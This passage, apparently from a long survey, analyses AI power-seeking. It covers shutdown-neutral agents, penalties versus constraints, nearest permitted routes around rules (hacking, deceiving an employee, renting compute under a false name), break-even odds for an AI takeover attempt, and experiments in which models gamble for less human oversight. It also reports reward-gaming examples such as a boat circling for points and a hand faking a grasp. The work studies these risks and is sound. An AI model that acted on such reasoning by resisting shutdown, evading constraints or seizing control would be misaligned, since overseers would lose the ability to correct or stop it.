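where the sum runs over the possible lengths *l*, and *u*ₗ(*X*ₗ) is the expected utility of *X* if the trajectory has length *l*. The formula for ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Without those probabilities, the agent behaves like a maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down. In the example, earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests.

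Although the proposal starts from incomplete preferences, it brings back most of the utility function. Thornley himself points out that the agent's preferences are complete over the options he expects it to face in use. The same sum that favors investing would favor acquiring money or computing power if they would be useful enough later. The gap in the agent's preferences removes its reason to resist shutdown but leaves many other reasons to gain power.

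It also means that the threat of shutdown doesn't deter the agent. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and stealing makes early shutdown 99 percent likely. If the agent keeps running, it earns a further $100 either way. It steals because stealing leaves it with more money both if it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) and if it keeps running ($102 rather than $101). Thornley accepts that this is a drawback but replies that the agent will then let people shut it down and retrain it to care about the law. Its designers would have to get its attitude to shutdown right on the first attempt, but they could correct its other objectives later.

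### Exploitation, commitment and training

Omohundro's exploitation argument applies to gaps in preferences as well as to cycles. Suppose the courier has arranged A+, and someone offers her B instead. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. If she is then offered A for B, she may accept again and end up with A, which is worse than the A+ she started with. She can avoid this by remembering that she gave up A+ and refusing anything worse than it.

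In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell raise the further objection that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them by committing themselves in advance or modifying themselves. Suppose the courier can save 20 minutes on her first job by using an extra liter of fuel, but only 2 minutes on her second. If she can't compare time with fuel and tosses a coin for each choice, she uses one extra liter on average and saves 11 minutes. If she commits to using the extra fuel only on the first job, she uses the same amount and saves 20 minutes. By committing, she has started to set an exchange rate between time and fuel.

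Sami Petersen replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that agents with gaps in their preferences need not follow dominated strategies. The courier only has to rule out using the extra fuel on the second job alone. She can still use it on the first job, on both or on neither, without ranking these plans. But if she saves fuel on the first job, she must also save it on the second, so her earlier choice constrains her as a preference would. An agent that avoided dominated strategies this way might settle on a plan in which it keeps running, and defend that plan against its operators. Neutrality should prevent this if defending the plan uses resources, so the reply depends on the agent remaining neutral after it commits to a plan.

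Commitments are also a problem for neutral agents. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent gets a profitable opportunity. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the opportunity arises. The agent does not value a longer trajectory for its own sake, but the robot makes a long trajectory more likely to be profitable. In Thornley's figures, expected earnings for the longer trajectory rise from $2.50 to about $3.33, while those for the shorter one stay at $2, so the agent builds the robot. If the robot costs $1, the agent does not build it. Thornley expects such commitments to be costly and agents to make them in the cheapest way, which people would probably notice.

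An agent may also prevent shutdown by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button. Thornley suggests having several independent ways to shut the agent down.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained such agents with a reward function that penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. This encourages the agent to vary the length and to pursue its goal effectively at whatever length it gets. They trained agents in simulated environments and also fine-tuned language models. On new tests, the simulated agents scored 11 or 18 percent higher on usefulness than ordinary agents, depending on the training method. But this score measures performance relative to the best possible for each length, so it leaves out the loss that Thorstad describes.

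A harder test put the language models in an unfamiliar setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Cullen and colleagues found that training lowered the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. It also almost eliminated the cases in which paying was the most likely choice. The training clearly generalized, but it didn't make the models fully neutral, since a neutral agent would never pay.

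Thorstad suggests an approach that does not need the gap. When he asks his dog to drop something it has picked up, the dog drops it, though without the request it would rather eat it. An agent could similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request would also be evidence that continuing could do harm. But this approach relies on the agent caring about what people want, whereas Thornley's is supposed to work even if the agent cares only about paperclips.

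### Plans that exclude options

Another way to limit power-seeking is to restrict the means a planner will consider. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people's intentions already work like this. Once the courier has decided to take the back roads, she no longer considers stops along the motorway. Her intention filters out options that conflict with it, which saves her from comparing every option with every other. In later work with David Israel and Martha Pollack, Bratman described a design for artificial agents that combines such a filter with an override, which lets some conflicting options through for consideration. A filter against taking power would not protect against options that the override let through.

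Sergio Tenenbaum's theory of instrumental rationality gives a different reason why a rational planner might pass up useful options. Tenenbaum explains in *Precis of rational powers in action* that people pursue long-term ends that leave partly open what would count as achieving them. The courier, for example, might want to run a good delivery business without having decided how many customers or how much profit would make it good.

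Tenenbaum also points out that pursuing an end takes time and leaves gaps: a person baking a cake also does things that are not means to baking it (*Rational Powers in Action III*). The basic requirement is to pursue sufficient means. *Rational Powers in Action II* traces this kind of view to Kant, who thought that a single principle connected willing an end with willing the means.

On such a view, the courier can take an afternoon off even if working would slightly improve her business. She doesn't have to acquire every road that would help, because her end doesn't set an amount of success to maximize. But she is still allowed to acquire one, and she may have to if the business is failing. A vague end therefore requires an agent to acquire power less often, but the agent may still find power attractive.

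Carlsmith's electrical-grid system, which plans to supply only one of its two towns, combines a filter with a bad objective. It might compare ways of rerouting electricity without considering a plan to hack into more computers or stop engineers from taking back control. The second town suffers, perhaps badly, but the engineers can still intervene.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith calls this selective blindness a "delicate dance", but he concedes that such systems might be easy to train, since training may select against even thinking about power-seeking. He says this would be great news for safety, even if the systems had other faults.

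How delicate it is depends partly on what the filter has to recognize. Bratman's courier can tell at once that a stop on the motorway conflicts with taking the back roads. But a spare generator, a contract with a supplier and access to another company's computers all give the grid system more control, and only some of them are a problem. A filter that excludes all such gains may leave the system unable to do its job, while one that excludes only the dangerous ones needs something to identify them first.

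### A constraint as a large penalty

Carlsmith notes that the line between never considering a plan and rating it very low is blurry. This suggests that we could turn any constraint back into a utility function by heavily penalizing the forbidden means.

Suppose supplying one town is worth 1 to the grid system and failing to do so is worth 0. Working within its limits succeeds 90 percent of the time, and taking extra computing power succeeds 97 percent of the time. With a penalty of *K* for taking the computing power, the second plan scores 0.97 − *K*. If *K* is 0.5, the system stays within its limits. But if a storm reduces the permitted plan's chance of success to 10 percent and doesn't affect the second plan, the second plan scores higher, 0.47 to 0.10, and the system takes the computing power, which a true constraint would still rule out.

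For this goal, any penalty above 1 is enough to enforce the constraint, because success is never worth more than 1. If the system instead valued every additional hour of electricity without limit, a large enough gain would outweigh any finite penalty. Replacing a constraint with a penalty therefore works only if we know the most the objective could be worth.

A large penalty also causes problems under uncertainty. Suppose *K* is 1,000, and an ordinary repair has a 1 in 500 chance of accidentally giving the system control that it shouldn't have. If the penalty covers accidents, the expected penalty is 2, which is more than the system's whole goal is worth, so it prefers to leave the town without electricity. A rule against deliberately taking power would allow the repair.

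A penalty and a constraint also differ when breaking a rule now would prevent more violations later. Suppose the grid system predicts that it will take power five times next year unless it takes power once today to change its own controls. A penalty of *K* for each violation favors taking power today, because *K* is less than 5*K*, whereas a constraint on what the system may do now still forbids it.

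Making the penalty infinite doesn't help, because every plan with any chance of a violation would then have the same score. A planner could instead minimize the chance of a violation first and use its ordinary objective only to break ties. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) lists a tie-breaking criterion of this kind as one of the objectives that expected reward can't express. The rule violates continuity, because no improvement on the ordinary objective can make up for even the slightest increase in the chance of a violation. It may also make the planner useless, because two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the planner would almost never use its ordinary objective.

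A penalty also requires the planner to evaluate the forbidden plan. The planner may understand exactly how to take power and hold back only because the penalty is large enough. If it underestimates the penalty, or training lowers the penalty, it already has a plan it can carry out. Carlsmith cites a recommendation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that developers should build systems that never search for ways to kill them, rather than systems that search and find none.

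### Aversion, attraction and ignorance

A planner might also dislike the act of seeking power, apart from its outcomes. Tarsney's main results do not cover this case, because his agent cares only about outcomes. He acknowledges that if an agent's aversion to seeking power could be arbitrarily strong, no kind of power would be certain to attract it. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is natural to suppose that an aversion to power-seeking is no more likely than an attraction to it. The two possibilities would then balance, and the usefulness of power could still make such an agent more likely than not to choose it.

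This is reasonable for an agent we know nothing about, but developers know a good deal about how they train an AI system. If they repeatedly reward it for asking permission and penalize it for taking control, they have some reason to expect it to be averse to taking control. Tarsney himself allows that real agents might predictably be disinclined to seek power.

Thorstad makes a related point about Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. He argues that AI systems likewise learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply what they have learned to new cases.

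But some of what we know about training gives reason to doubt that it produces an aversion to power. Carlsmith mentions that a system might come to value power for its own sake because having it went along with good performance in training. Training also penalizes only the power-seeking that developers notice, so it could teach a narrower aversion to getting caught. Whether aversion or attraction is stronger therefore depends on how the developers trained the system, and we can't settle it by appealing to symmetry. Even a real aversion may not determine whether an AI seeks power, since Carlsmith's later work treats such an inhibition as one factor in the AI's decision.

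### The nearest permitted route

A constraint can also fail while the planner obeys it. The objective still favors whatever the forbidden plan would have achieved, so the planner looks for another way to achieve it. Writers on AI safety call this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. Suppose the grid system has these plans:

| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Hack into another company's computers | 0.97 |
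| Persuade an employee there to share access | 0.96 |
| Rent the computers under a false name | 0.95 |
| Work within its limits | 0.90 |

If developers forbid hacking, a maximizer persuades the employee. If they also forbid that, it rents the computers under a false name. It works within its limits only when the rules cover every better plan, including any the developers haven't thought of. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.85 might stop sooner, but only if it considered the last plan early enough.

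Carlsmith describes the same difficulty with imperfect objectives. Advanced AI is useful partly because it finds solutions that people would not think of, but this also makes it hard to predict how a system will satisfy an instruction without doing what its designers wanted. In one of his examples, an AI system rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-racing course learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. In another, a system trained to grasp an object learned to move its hand so that it only looked to its trainers as if it was grasping.

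A general rule, such as "do not gain control that nobody has authorized", would cover all the dangerous plans in the table. The system would need a way to tell which plans break the rule, and it may sometimes misjudge them. A planner that searches widely and picks the highest-scoring permitted plan is especially likely to pick one that was wrongly permitted, because the plans that the rule should have excluded are often the ones that score best. This can happen even if the planner is not trying to evade the rule.

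A gap works differently because Thornley's agent, if its training succeeds, has no preference for later shutdown, so forbidding one way of delaying shutdown gives it no reason to look for another. The constraint can also be much weaker. Thornley doubts that developers can train an aversion to resisting shutdown that is strong and general enough to work by itself, but he points out that even a weak and patchy aversion would give the agent some reason not to resist. An ordinary planner would resist anyway if it gained enough by staying on, but a neutral one sees no gain in staying on that could outweigh the aversion.

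## From a reason to gain power to a decision to gain it

A planner's aversion to taking power may be weaker than its desire for what the power could achieve, and a permitted plan may be much worse than a forbidden one. To predict what the planner will do, we need to know which option it prefers once it has considered everything it cares about. Knowing that power would be useful to it, or that something counts against seeking power, isn't enough.

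### Three claims about power

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- **Goal realization.** Some means, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

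When Bostrom states his thesis, he asserts goal realization and infers goal pursuit from it. Thorstad objects that this moves from a claim about single goals to a claim about agents, which have many goals. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He may sometimes compromise on these values, but he won't abandon them even for a great gain.

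Catastrophic goal pursuit also makes a claim about how much power AI systems would pursue. Most people want to be paid every month, far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks people rarely seek such control partly because they expect to fail and partly because most of them find world domination unappealing. So even if AI systems pursue power as commonly as people pursue money, it doesn't follow that they would pursue a catastrophic amount of power.

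However, the argument for existential risk may not require quite this form of catastrophic goal pursuit. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that AI systems might at first seek only somewhat more freedom or resources. If enough of them did so independently, they could together leave people with little power, even though no single system had sought control over everyone. Carlsmith points out that anyone making this version of the argument must explain why so many systems would go wrong within a short enough time.

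Thorstad (2024) had already complained, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, that formal results tend to establish something other than catastrophic goal pursuit, such as that agents would keep their options open or avoid shutdown. A 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares comes closer to showing catastrophe. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the state of each region. The agent doesn't mind draining resources from a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to drain any region whose resources would produce more utility elsewhere, which could be catastrophic if people live there. But this result follows from how the agent weighs regions against each other, which the model has to assume, and Thorstad argues that it owes little to instrumental convergence.

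### How much misalignment the argument requires

A common argument for catastrophic goal pursuit is that people will soon deploy many misaligned AI agents, and that these agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. An agent is misaligned, roughly, if its goals are undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad replies that an agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned in this sense. People may well deploy agents with such faults, but nobody should expect those agents to overthrow humanity.

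The argument therefore needs a much stronger kind of misalignment, and Thorstad suggests two. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent gives far too little weight to the badness of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of success would outweigh that badness. If an AI system would gain 20 units of value from taking power, and the harm to people counts for 50 on the same scale, it leaves people in charge. It would take power if catastrophic underweighting reduced the 50 to 10, or if rapid swamping raised the 20 to 200.

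Thorstad accepts that training can give AI systems somewhat wrong goals, but doubts that the faults will be this large. He discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumors so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would consider doing this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This counts against the older picture of an AI system that takes instructions absurdly literally. It is weaker evidence about what a planner would do with a real opportunity, since a system can know why people object to a plan without giving the objection much weight.

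Thorstad also writes that the AI would have to be "utterly unconcerned" with the consequences of taking power, which is stronger than the argument requires. In the example of rapid swamping, the AI would still take power even if it counted the harm to people as 150, because it would gain 200.

If taking power were certain to succeed, these amounts would matter only for determining whether the AI prefers the world in which it has taken power to the one in which it hasn't. Their sizes matter more when the attempt might fail.

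### Carlsmith's four factors

In 2025, Carlsmith set out conditions to make his earlier account of instrumental convergence less vague. These conditions also cover an AI's incentives. Seeking power has to be the better choice overall, and it isn't enough that some part of the AI's motivation gives it a reason to do so.

Critics had made this point before. A comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* quotes Gallow, who wrote in 2023 that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he was unlikely to try to become one because he valued the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail. Carlsmith replied that his 2021 report had discussed costs and benefits, for example in its section on controlling an AI's circumstances, but agreed that its treatment of instrumental convergence was among its weakest parts.

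His newer framework compares two options, the AI's best plan for "going rogue", which means seeking power in ways that people did not intend, and its best plan that does not involve this. Besides the chance of success, Carlsmith considers four factors:

- **Satisfaction:** how good the AI finds its best alternative to going rogue.
- **Ambition:** how much it values the power it would have if it succeeded.
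- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed.
- **Failure aversion:** how much it dislikes trying and failing.

Carlsmith illustrates these factors with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, and who thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job and her salary. She would have to move abroad under a new name, so her ambition is how much she wants $10 million *as a fugitive*, which may be much less than she would want it otherwise. Her inhibition includes her reluctance to lie and steal. Her failure aversion depends on how she might fail, because being locked out of the system unnoticed is much better than being arrested.

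How much an AI wants power also depends on what kind of power it could get. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of someone who would happily accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but might not want to rule it if they had to bomb it into a wasteland first, even if they had no moral objection to bombing. An AI that needed help from other AIs with different goals would also have to share what it gained.

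### The break-even chance of success

Suppose an AI values the power it could gain at 100 and the cost of getting there at 20, so that success is worth 80. Failure is worth 0, and carrying on as normal is worth 60. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth

80*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 80*p*,

which is more than 60 only if *p* is greater than 0.75. With the employee's even odds, the attempt would be worth 40, so the AI would carry on as normal. It would do so even though it wants the power and has a good chance of getting it.

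In general, if success is worth *S*, carrying on as normal *N*, and failure *F*, and if success is better than normality and normality better than failure, the AI goes ahead when

*p* > (*N* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*).

We can see the effect of each factor by changing one at a time.

| Change | Success | Normality | Failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60 | 0 | more than 75% |
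| More satisfaction | 80 | 70 | 0 | more than 87.5% |
| More ambition (power worth 140) | 120 | 60 | 0 | more than 50% |
| More inhibition (cost of 35) | 65 | 60 | 0 | more than 92% |
| Much more inhibition (cost of 45) | 55 | 60 | 0 | none is high enough |
| More failure aversion | 80 | 60 | −60 | more than 86% |
| Nothing to lose | 80 | 0 | 0 | any chance at all |

People can therefore make an attempt to gain power less attractive without giving the AI perfect goals. Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do. He compares this to how societies prevent crime: they teach children that stealing is wrong and also make it hard to get away with.

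Option control could work even on an AI with no inhibitions. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers a superintelligent AI that wants to make paperclips and gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc that people own, which it can buy or steal. If people can credibly punish theft, the AI does better by buying, so it buys. The result applies only to an AI that can't escape punishment.

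An attempt can look much better if a model leaves out the possibility of failure. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, describes an AI that earns a reward *r* at each step and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. If it cooperates, there is a chance *d* at each step that people shut it down for good. It can instead take control at a one-time cost *C*, after which nobody can shut it down. The two choices are worth

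cooperating: *r*/(1 − γ(1 − *d*))

taking control: γ*r*/(1 − γ) − *C*.

With γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown at each step, cooperating is worth about 50*r* and taking control is worth 99*r* − *C*. The AI therefore takes control if *C* is less than about 49*r*. But Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds. If failure led to immediate shutdown, the AI would need more than a 51 percent chance of success even if *C* were zero.

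### How much of a utility function the decision uses

A single decision uses very little of the utility function, although the function seems to return because the calculation multiplies degrees of value by probabilities. The three values affect the choice only through the ratio (*N* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*), which gives normality's position on the scale from failure to success. Values of 4 for success, 3 for normality and 0 for failure would lead to the same choice as 80, 60 and 0.

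A planner could even make this choice without assigning any values, as long as it is willing to go ahead when its chance of success is above 75 percent and unwilling when it is below. A planner can have a threshold like this without maximizing expected utility. For example, if the AI weighted chances by squaring them, as the risk-weighted courier does, it would go ahead only when 80*p*² was greater than 60, which requires a chance of about 87 percent.

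The full utility function becomes useful when we want to infer the switching point from an AI's other choices. Nobody can safely watch an AI decide whether to take over the world, so forecasters have to rely on smaller decisions. An expected utility maximizer would use the same utilities in those decisions as in the decision about takeover, but forecasters would still need smaller decisions that reveal how it values the possible outcomes of that choice.

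If we know only that the AI ranks success above normality and normality above failure, we usually can't tell what it will do. As with the courier's choice of roads, the ranking favors an attempt to gain power only if the attempt carries no more risk of the worst outcome than the alternative. The ranking is therefore enough to predict an attempt only near the absolute power that Tarsney discusses, unless the AI ranks the outcomes differently.

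One such case is an AI with inhibitions so strong that it ranks normality above success, so it never tries to gain power, whatever the odds. At the other extreme, an AI finds normality no better than failure, so any chance of success is worth taking. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, think a misaligned AI could easily be in the second position. If it openly pursued its own goals, people would quickly modify it or shut it down, so rebelling might be its only hope of achieving much.

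They propose giving such systems something to lose, by paying them to cooperate and letting them spend the money largely as they like. How much this would cost depends on how the AI values different amounts of resources. Suppose it has an even chance of taking over the universe and would get nothing if it failed. If each extra unit of resources is worth the same to it, people would have to offer more than half the universe. Now suppose the value of *w* dollars to it is

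*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*),

which rises steeply at first and then levels off just below 1. Even if the AI thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that people will pay, Thornley and MacAskill calculate that an offer of about $394 is enough. Both AIs rank more resources above less, yet one demands half the universe and the other a few hundred dollars.

The cheaper deal fails if the AI is too confident that it can take over. If it sees a 52 percent chance of taking over and only a 51 percent chance that the offer will be honored, no payment is large enough, because the utility it assigns to any sum is at most 1.

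### An AI that could take power easily

In much of the classic literature, a superintelligent AI could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Carlsmith argues that this assumption greatly simplifies the AI's decision. If success is almost guaranteed, the AI has little reason to worry about failure. If there are many ways to succeed, it can probably find one that doesn't conflict with its inhibitions. It then only has to consider having taken over somewhat better than its best alternative. In the break-even formula, as *p* approaches 1, the condition for going ahead approaches *S* > *N*, which depends only on how the AI ranks the two outcomes.

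Carlsmith notes that ease and variety are separate advantages, though he expects them to go together. For example, an AI might be sure to succeed, but only by a method that required killing people. If it was unwilling to kill, it wouldn't use that method, however likely it was to work.

"Nearly certain" can be a demanding standard, because the less an AI has to gain from power, the safer the attempt has to be. In another version of Bostrom's paperclip example, an AI asked for a single paperclip takes over the world to make sure the paperclip exists. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that this is much less appealing if the attempt has even a 1 percent chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed. If the AI is already 99.9 percent sure that the paperclip exists, an attempt with that risk lowers its chance of reaching its goal to at most 99 percent,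 so it should not try.

An AI could also care about things that a takeover would interrupt. The same post describes someone who wants to make one paperclip and spend the next week with their family. If taking over the world means a month away from home, they may reasonably prefer to stay and be slightly less sure of the paperclip. We could assume an AI powerful enough to take over without giving up anything else it wants, but that is a stronger assumption about its power.

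Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, expect a sufficiently superior AI to find takeover very beneficial, with little downside. They add that an AI can seek power even when it has a more effective way to pursue its goal. Drinking water may be the most important thing people do to stay alive, but they still look after their health in other ways. An AI that can do many things at once might use the best specialized means and also seek power. This reply addresses the risk of seeking power less well than the time and attention required, since people who discovered the attempt might stop both activities.

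A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* raises a different difficulty, which is that as an AI becomes more capable, taking over becomes easier but may offer less advantage over trade and compromise. If lawful business were worth 79 to the AI, a successful takeover 80 and a failed one nothing, it would need a chance of success above 98.75 percent. Another commenter expects misaligned AIs to value any harmless alternative at close to zero, in which case a takeover might be worth attempting even at poor odds. The two disagree about how much of what it wants such an AI could get while people remained in charge.

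Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI could take over easily if capabilities rise very quickly. He doesn't think this is obvious, because many slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and some would be helping to guard and monitor the new one. In the comments on his earlier post, he wrote that he knew of no "very clean argument" for expecting dangerous power-seeking from AIs that can't take over easily. Instead, he saw a list of challenges, which become more worrying as takeover gets easier.

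### What rough comparison can predict

People make such decisions without a precise utility function. The employee can conclude that stealing isn't worth it without putting a dollar value on her reputation. In his 2025 version of the framework, Carlsmith generally assumes only that an AI considers how likely different results are and gives more weight to the likelier ones. The AI need not strictly calculate expected values or have a consistent utility function. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a system can depart from expected value maximization and still respond to the usefulness of power. Even a system guided by rules of thumb might do so if training had selected those rules because they were useful.

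This seems enough to start the argument, but it makes the predictions less precise. Suppose we know only that an AI values success at between 70 and 90, carrying on as normal at between 50 and 65, and failure at 0. The lowest possible break-even chance of success is 50/90, or about 56 percent, and the highest is 65/70, or about 93 percent. We can predict that the AI will hold back if its chance of success is below 56 percent and go ahead if it is above 93 percent, but we can't predict what it will do in between.

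Rough comparison also lets us predict the direction of change. Other things equal, the employee is less likely to steal if her job improves or the payment system becomes harder to hack. Carlsmith notes that the framework works best when the factors are fairly separate, and they may not be. Closer monitoring would reduce the employee's chance of getting away with the theft, but she might resent it and like her job less. We would then need to know which effect was stronger.

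Recent experiments on language models show how a rough disposition can be reliable in clear cases and inaccurate near the break-even point. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models toward the degree of risk aversion in the $394 example. Such an agent takes a certain $40 over an even chance of $100, but prefers a 75 percent chance of $600 to a certain $5. In four tests that changed the format of the decision, for example by replacing probabilities with words like "likely", the best trained versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time on average. But a Gemma model trained the same way answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question close to its intended switching point.

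Other models do calculate expected values. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found that newer models are more likely to choose this way. In one scenario, a model chose between a guaranteed share of decisions it could make without human review and a gamble with equal chances of 80% and 10%, which averages 45%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both took the gamble over a guaranteed 34%, citing its higher average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also worked out the average, but declined the gamble even when the guaranteed share was only 14%. It answered that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight could catch its errors. To predict a model's choice, we therefore need to know what it values as well as whether it calculates.

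Mikaelson and colleagues also found that a model's attitude to risk can change with the stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for gambles worth $10 on average, but for gambles worth $10 million it would accept a guaranteed amount about 8 percent below the average instead. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure rose from about 10 to 24 percent. A switching point measured in small decisions may therefore be wrong for large ones. The gambles all had even odds, and the researchers warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts as an agent.

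## Whether trained AI systems have the objectives the argument needs

An AI system has a break-even point for seeking power only if it has objectives and plans toward them. Developers train a modern AI system's neural network until it performs well, rather than writing objectives into it. The finished system may pursue an objective in everything it does, pursue one only until a task is over, or just repeat responses that worked in training.

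### Grace's equivocation charge

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that the usual case for AI risk may rely on two different meanings of "goal-directed". One step is that people will build goal-directed systems because they are useful. A later step is that goal-directed systems will want control over anything that affects their goals. Grace accepts the later step for utility maximizers, at least for many utility functions. But the systems that companies want may be much less goal-directed than utility maximizers, and in that case no single meaning of the term makes both steps true.

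Grace calls systems that push toward goals without maximizing utility "pseudo-agents". Every real system is one, because full maximization takes too much computation, but some come much closer to maximizing than others. A thermostat is very far from it, while a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire is much closer. She also imagines a robot made of a huge number of fixed rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might reliably tidy a house, but it would not look for new ways to tidy it, and nothing in it would push it to become more coherent.

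Customers want goal-directed systems because they can hand over an objective without working out the steps. But if a maximizer does real damage whenever someone specifies its goal slightly wrong, customers would notice smaller versions of this problem long before any catastrophe and have a reason to buy something tamer. Grace adds that employers often prefer employees who predictably follow rules to those who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

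Grace also doubts that a system repairing its own inconsistencies would necessarily end up as a maximizer. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as worse than pears, so it lowers oranges to the level of pears. It now prefers bananas to oranges, but the cycle remains. Grace guesses that most repairs would do better than this one. She argues that pressures toward coherence are limited in strength, and that nobody has measured how strong they are or how coherent a system must be before it is dangerous.

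The same objection can be made to Carlsmith's argument, since it needs planners that companies want to deploy and that would also seek power. He warned that it is easy to slide between weaker and stronger notions of planning. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them.

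In one such version, a system can be far from a maximizer and still plan well enough to see how power would be useful to it. To run a business, it needs a model of customers, competitors and regulators, and it would be able to use the same model to work out what it could do with more money, more computing power or less oversight. Grace herself says that humans may not be very far along the spectrum but are close enough to utility maximizers to be alarming.

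This reply is good but incomplete, because a system can see what power is for without taking it. In one future that Grace describes, AI systems try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They make strategic plans and forecast business conditions, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because their designers didn't give them that kind of behavior pattern. They probably understand what power would do for them, but like Carlsmith's grid system, they don't take up certain plans. Defining "goal-directed" more carefully can't settle whether real systems are like this.

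### Habits, tasks and lasting objectives

Suppose a coding agent often scored highly in training after opening the file of tests that would grade its work, and it still opens such files. Several dispositions could explain this behavior.

| What the agent learned | If the file stops affecting its score | Once its work has a grade |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of opening test files | it opens the file anyway | it does nothing more until it meets another such file |
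| An objective of scoring well on the current task | it looks for whatever does affect the score | it has no use for any access it gained |
| A lasting objective, such as influence over its own training | it opens the file only if that helps with the lasting objective | it may keep its access for later |

A habit can lead the agent to gain access to something, but only in situations that resemble its training. An objective confined to the task gives it a reason to find new kinds of access, but only if they help achieve the objective before the task ends. Only an objective that lasts beyond the task gives it a reason to build up power from one task to the next.

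### Whether models' choices fit a utility function

The evidence closest to the older picture comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), which tested whether a consistent utility function could account for language models' choices across many scenarios. More capable models had more coherent preferences. The paper also examined whether the models value lotteries by their expected utility.

Unlike the fit of Shah's function for the spinning robot, this kind of fit is not trivial, because the same outcomes come up in many different choices. Suppose a model has to pick one outcome from each of the 45 pairs that can be made from ten outcomes. If it tossed a coin for each pair, the chance that its answers contained no cycle would be about one in ten million. Answers that fit a ranking of the ten outcomes are therefore good evidence that they aren't produced by chance, and adding lotteries makes the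 test even harder.

When a language model's choices fit a utility function, the reason is not always clear, because its answers can change when the same options appear in a different order or in different words. Averaging can hide this. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, and a researcher presents each pair in both orders, the model picks each option half the time and looks indifferent. A utility function can fit such averages well even though the model's choices don't depend on what the options are. To rule this out, researchers would have to check that individual answers stay the same when the options are reordered or reworded.

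Even if a model's stated preferences were stable, they might not guide its plans. A model trained on human text could give coherent answers because it can predict what a sensible person would say, just as it can write a business plan without wanting the business to succeed. *Utility Engineering* raises this possibility, asking whether models merely parrot opinions or have values that shape their decisions. The coherence it found is evidence that models rate outcomes consistently from one question to the next, which is more structure than Carlsmith's premise requires. But to predict whether a model will gain access or resources, we also need to know whether it uses those ratings when it acts.

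### Consistent and inconsistent failures

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) starts from models' errors instead of their preferences. If a model attempts the same task many times, its error has two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. On a multiple-choice test, a model with high bias keeps picking the same wrong answer, and a model with high variance picks inconsistently. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

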